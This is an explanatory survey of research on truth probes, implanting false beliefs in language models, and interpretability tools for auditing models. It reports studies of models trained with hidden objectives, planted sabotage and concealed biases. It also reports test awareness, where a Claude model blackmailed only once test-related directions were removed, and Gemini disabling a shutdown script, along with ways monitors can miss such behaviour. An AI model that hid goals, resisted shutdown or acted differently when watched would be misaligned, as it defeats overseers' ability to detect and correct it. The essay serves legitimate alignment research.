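Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained an earlier truth probe that was right more than 80 percent of the time on common facts. Their data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. They found the consistency method fragile too.

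Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, suggest that what a truth probe detects depends partly on which layer it reads. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on other statements of that kind. But from layer 4 to layer 10, they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, treating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe would do this if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both forms. The model seems to represent the association in early layers and what the whole sentence claims about it in later ones.

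*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. It also finds that when a model has a clear direction for truth, a simple probe is enough to find it.

Probes are still less reliable on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on five cities scored 0.82. The information was there, but the direction the first probe had learned mostly missed it. On longer sums, even probes trained on the same kind of sum did poorly. The researchers did not check how well the models could answer these questions,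 so some probes may have failed because the model did not know the answer.

The instructions in a prompt also affect the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. But probes trained on one-step sums now transferred perfectly to simple facts, up from a score of 0.96 without instructions. Asking a model to judge a statement seems to change how it represents the statement's truth, which makes it harder to tell what the model believed before it was asked.

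*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally fail on new tasks and that the directions for different tasks are often perpendicular, though some pairs of tasks overlap. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model has some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work only for one, which would reconcile the mixed results. Its probes transferred well between most subjects, including logic, fiction and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the subjects together did well on all of them, so a general direction does exist. However, finding it required examples from every subject, which a uniform representation of truth was supposed to make unnecessary.

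Such probes could be important for monitoring models for lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion weights. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors worked better on the more capable ones. Cooney then tested 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and confirmed those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models. A detector that read the written reasoning was still right 82 percent of the time, counting lies and honest answers equally. It did this well partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

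### Answers a model recognises but does not give

Probes can also be useful when a model simply gets something wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold facts that their answers do not show. They define how well a model knows the answer to a question as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scores higher. The scores can be external, such as the model's probability of writing the answer, or internal, from a probe that reads its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal scores rank the answers better than any external ones do.

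The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about who people married, which companies made products, which labels musicians recorded for and who wrote books. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, and added the right answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct. They trained the internal probe on separate questions.

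One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" 1 percent, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight comparisons. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them. Its answers when asked whether each one was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

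On average, the probe's score was 40 percent higher than the best external score, in relative terms. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama, mainly because asking Llama to judge each answer already worked well. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

These results show that a failure to answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. They are weaker evidence that the model believes it. Recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, and the probe only had to recognise it. The probe might also combine pieces of information that the model itself never combines. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether the models knew related facts, such as that Volvo makes buses, and they used only one wording of each question. The hidden knowledge was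 also not easy to exploit. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32 percent if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### Implanting a false belief

If researchers could give a model a belief, they would know what to look for when they tested it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts of four kinds in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time:

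- events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025;
- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of the distance instead of the square.

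They compared three methods. The first put the most persuasive prompt they could find before the conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent method that changes selected weights, as ROME does. For the third, they had a language model write roughly 40,000 documents, including news stories, textbooks and academic papers, that treated the false fact as true. They then trained the model under study on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

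The first group of tests checked whether the models used the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write software for a smart oven, write safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. Prompted models and those trained on the documents generally used the false fact, except when it was egregious. The edited models did badly, but Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into single sentences for AlphaEdit, and such methods weren't designed for this kind of change.

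The researchers next tested whether the models would keep the false fact when challenged. They told a model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had it debate another model that pointed out contradictions. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, and the edited ones did no better. The models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference. For example, Qwen3-32B recalled the common advice to bake at 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

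Training on documents failed mainly for egregiously false claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but did not treat it as true in every setting. When the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

The third group of tests used probes. Ordinary truth probes marked most of the false facts as true in both the models trained on documents and the prompted models, although the prompted models often stopped asserting those facts when challenged. A truth probe may therefore detect what a model treats as true for the purposes of a conversation rather than what it will keep asserting when challenged.

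Slocum and colleagues then made the test stricter by implanting 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and training probes to tell them apart. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all the invented events set after the training data ended and three of the five false versions of earlier events. The probes relied partly on how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, so detecting a false fact does not prove that the model disbelieved it.

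### One model that accepts any fact

The document method requires a new training run for every set of facts. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to believe whatever appeared in a special tag in its prompt (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*). They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and tested it on facts it had not seen. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it.

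On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 percent before training to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. When the model had to reason from the fact, it did nearly as well as models trained on that fact alone, except for events after the end of its original training data. The model also gave in more easily when users objected.

Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the middle layers. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but not when the newly trained model did. The newly trained model therefore did not seem to contain an obvious hidden objection, although it could represent doubt in a form the lens does not detect.

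They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag. This improved many of its scores but made them harder to trust, because the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact more strongly. The same concern applies to any test of belief that developers also use in training.

Training models on documents about a single false fact also made them much worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking about places such as Hogwarts and names invented for the test. The model trained to read the tag kept most of this ability. Training on documents can implant a more convincing belief than editing does, but it changes more than that one belief.

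### Does a belief have to be something inside the model?

Some critics think the search for beliefs in language models is misguided. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and as a result people track the truth about many things. Tracking the truth could similarly help a model predict text.

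Beckmann and Queloz discuss a related objection based on the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary "Blockhead", a machine that seems intelligent only because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. Nobody could tell such a machine from a thinking one by its replies alone, so Beckmann and Queloz look at evidence from inside the model. They draw on accounts in which an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour and explains why that behaviour succeeds. The state must also be able to be wrong. For instance, when researchers strengthened Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude said that it was the bridge. This counts as an error if training gave the feature the function of tracking the bridge.

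It is harder to say what role a truth direction acquires in training. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people write many false things. A direction that tracked what most writers accept would often help prediction as much as one that tracked the truth, and the two would agree on nearly all the simple facts researchers use to find them. Researchers could use disputed or mistaken claims to tell the two apart, but they lack reliable labels for those claims.

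Another objection is that models may have beliefs, but a belief need not be an internal object. On some philosophical accounts, to believe something is to behave in ways that make sense given that belief. People successfully attributed beliefs to each other for thousands of years without seeing inside anyone's head. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this behavioural view as a possible account of belief in general. Their reason for looking inside language models was practical. In 2024, they thought a model's behaviour was too limited to reveal its beliefs, while its activations were easy to inspect.

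That reason is weaker now that models write software and carry out long tasks, which gives researchers more behaviour to interpret. On the behavioural view, the cake and gravity experiments test belief directly, and probes provide only supporting evidence. The model used the false law of gravity in calculations but rejected it when checking a text, and there may then be no further fact about whether it "really" believed the law. A belief would not have to be stored in one place in the weights, although researchers would still have to explain how the weights produce such a pattern of behaviour.

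## How much can developers do without a full explanation?

Developers release language models without knowing how the models store most facts or whether the models believe what they write. How much this matters depends on what a developer needs to find out. A developer may be able to check whether a model cheats or deceives its users without understanding most of what happens inside it.

### Why Google DeepMind gave up on reverse engineering

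Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, used to aim for a nearly complete account of how a network works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains why the team dropped that aim. Sparse autoencoders kept leaving large errors, and experiments were hard to interpret because networks compensate for disabled components. Models had also begun to reason at length and use tools, so a single decision could depend on thousands of runs of the network.

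The team now thinks that networks have some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help performance. Researchers have made progress on understanding the readable structure but very little on the rules of thumb, which the team is willing to leave unexplained.

It also judges progress differently. In 2024 it spent much of its time making sparse autoencoders more accurate, without knowing what a smaller error would let anyone do. It now picks a task with a checkable result, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and tries the simplest methods first.

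Sometimes the simplest method, reading a model's written reasoning, is enough to explain its behavior. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut it down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and traced this to confusion over two instructions it could not both follow. When the prompt said that shutting down took priority over the problems, the model always complied. The explanation may not hold for every model, since Palisade researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.

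The team's main example of a useful internal tool comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had fallen to zero. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers computed a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

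The researchers did not need to know how the model recognised a test, so this is a good argument for partial tools. However, the vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it could then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but says researchers have to check for it.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever performs best on those tasks, even if it doesn't produce understanding. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may lead to the most important discoveries, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. The objection matters most to someone who wants to know how a model stores facts, and is less persuasive to a developer who soon has to decide whether to release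 a model.

### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether auditors could find a problem deliberately put into a model. One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret objective, and four other teams tried to work out what it was.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The first group trained Claude on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models shared, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The group then trained Claude to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, a team had to find the objective behind this behavior, which was to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

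*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Amodei reported that some of the successful teams had made productive use of interpretability tools. But four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed. Google DeepMind also notes that the data the auditors received included some of the suspicious documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search through the training data.

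AI agents can repeat the audit many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, while many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings found it in 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to finding it.

However, the two kinds of help overlapped. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that those agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an index to the training data.

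Reading outputs alone was not enough in a later replication of the experiment. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way. They tried to draw out its secret by having it write the user's side of a conversation or continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. These methods had revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples from the original model, but they almost never worked on the replication.

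The copy did contain one suggestive feature, which was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the invented documents. The sparse autoencoder had found this feature without being trained on those documents. But in the ordinary version of Llama, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor could easily have overlooked it.

### Turning activations into sentences

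Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that auditors could use without the training data and without having to interpret features. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector, h, in place of a token and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.

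Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to h. The finished NLAs recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these guesses before reinforcement learning started, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. To check whether the two parts shared a private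 code, they reordered and paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well, so it seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case where the answer was in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

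In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

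The researchers also used NLAs to look for test awareness that the model did not express. For each response, they read the descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those the model never said it suspected a test. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for programming, and both were about designing tests. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the rate was 26 percent on a standard set of programming problems and under 1 percent in real conversations.

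The measure fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model away from its representation of being tested, which is good evidence that the measure tracks something real. But it does not show how strongly the model suspects a test. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, it mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the relevant part of a long response fell outside the 50 tokens.

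#### How a description can be wrong

NLAs often invent details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs were more reliable about general themes than about names and quotations, and that an NLA's statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for statements about the text the model had read, and nobody can check in the same way whether the model "suspects" or "plans" something.

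The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may infer more from an activation than the original model did. If an activation contains "exam format" and "moral dilemma", the verbaliser could write that the model thinks someone is testing it, even if the model never drew that conclusion. The initial training adds to this concern because it teaches the verbaliser to write in the style of Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

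The researchers tested a description of a planned rhyme by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description captured something that influenced the output, though not the whole plan.

Agents that could use the NLA found the model's hidden objective without access to the training data, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not help. But the researchers had chosen a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located features for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network produced explanations that mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive. Someone auditing a new model would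 not know which layer to choose. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so using it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### Are partial tools reliable enough?

When Amodei set a goal of detecting most problems in a model by 2027, he compared the eventual tool to an MRI scan, which doctors use to diagnose a disease and then check whether treatment is working. In April 2025 he thought a true "MRI for AI" was likely within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful models could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

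Tests from 2026 suggest that the goal is still some way off. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the model. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

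Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate on some models and lowered it on others. On the models trained hardest not to reveal their hidden behavior, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Part of the problem was the agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. When one model had learned to cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Better auditors would probably get more out of the same tools, and the study came out before NLAs, but a 58 percent success rate with ten guesses is still too low for reliable detection.

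Some researchers want more than a high detection rate. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in ten million. A test of a million conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it, but a billion conversations after release would contain about 100 cases. Jacob Hilton works on this problem at the Alignment Research Center.

Some researchers want to calculate from a model's weights how likely it is to behave in a certain way, even when the behavior is too rare to show up in tests. A full mathematical proof is probably out of reach for a large model, so they study a weaker kind of argument that treats quantities inside the network as independent unless someone has found a connection between them. Suppose a dangerous action requires two internal conditions, each of which holds for one input in 100,000. If no one has found a connection between them, the estimate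 is one in 10 billion, but the true figure could be as high as one in 100,000 if the same phrase triggers both.

Partial understanding may therefore not be enough for such a calculation, since a single missed connection can make the estimate wrong by a factor of 100,000. The result would also not be a strict guarantee. Practical results so far are modest. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Hilton estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in small transformers. Searching for inputs that produced the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and both beat random sampling.

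In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda doubts that anyone will understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" some people want. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises the alternative as picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. Such a tool would catch a given concept about 81 percent of the time. Three independent checks that good would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time, but the checks may not be independent. For example, a model that never puts its intentions into words, even internally, could escape both an NLA and someone reading its written reasoning.

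### Is it enough to test behaviour?

People took aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They relied on experience of its effects, and regulators still judge new drugs mainly by trials. If the same approach suits language models, developers should test a model thoroughly, monitor it after release, and treat an explanation of how it works as a bonus.

Behavioural tests can catch serious problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for the saboteurs and two harmless models. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly. The automated reports alone identified only one saboteur,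 because the clear evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts.

These saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues say a model that hid it or recognised the audit would be harder to catch. *How to train your model organism* (2026) supports the point about hiding. Among models with planted biases, audits that used only outputs succeeded more often when a model tended to mention its bias (a correlation of 0.79).

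The comparison with drugs is weakest here, because aspirin works the same way in a trial as outside one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a test. Anthropic's researchers later found a similar effect with the Jacobian lens. In 180 runs of a blackmail scenario, a Claude model never blackmailed anyone. When the researchers removed the directions associated with being tested, it used blackmail in 13 runs.

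Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise. In 2026, OpenAI took about 1.3 million real conversations, removed the old model's replies and had a new model write its own. OpenAI used these replies to predict how often the new model would behave badly after release, and the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rates. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones. However, the method can't detect behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and old conversations contain few tasks that only the new model can do.
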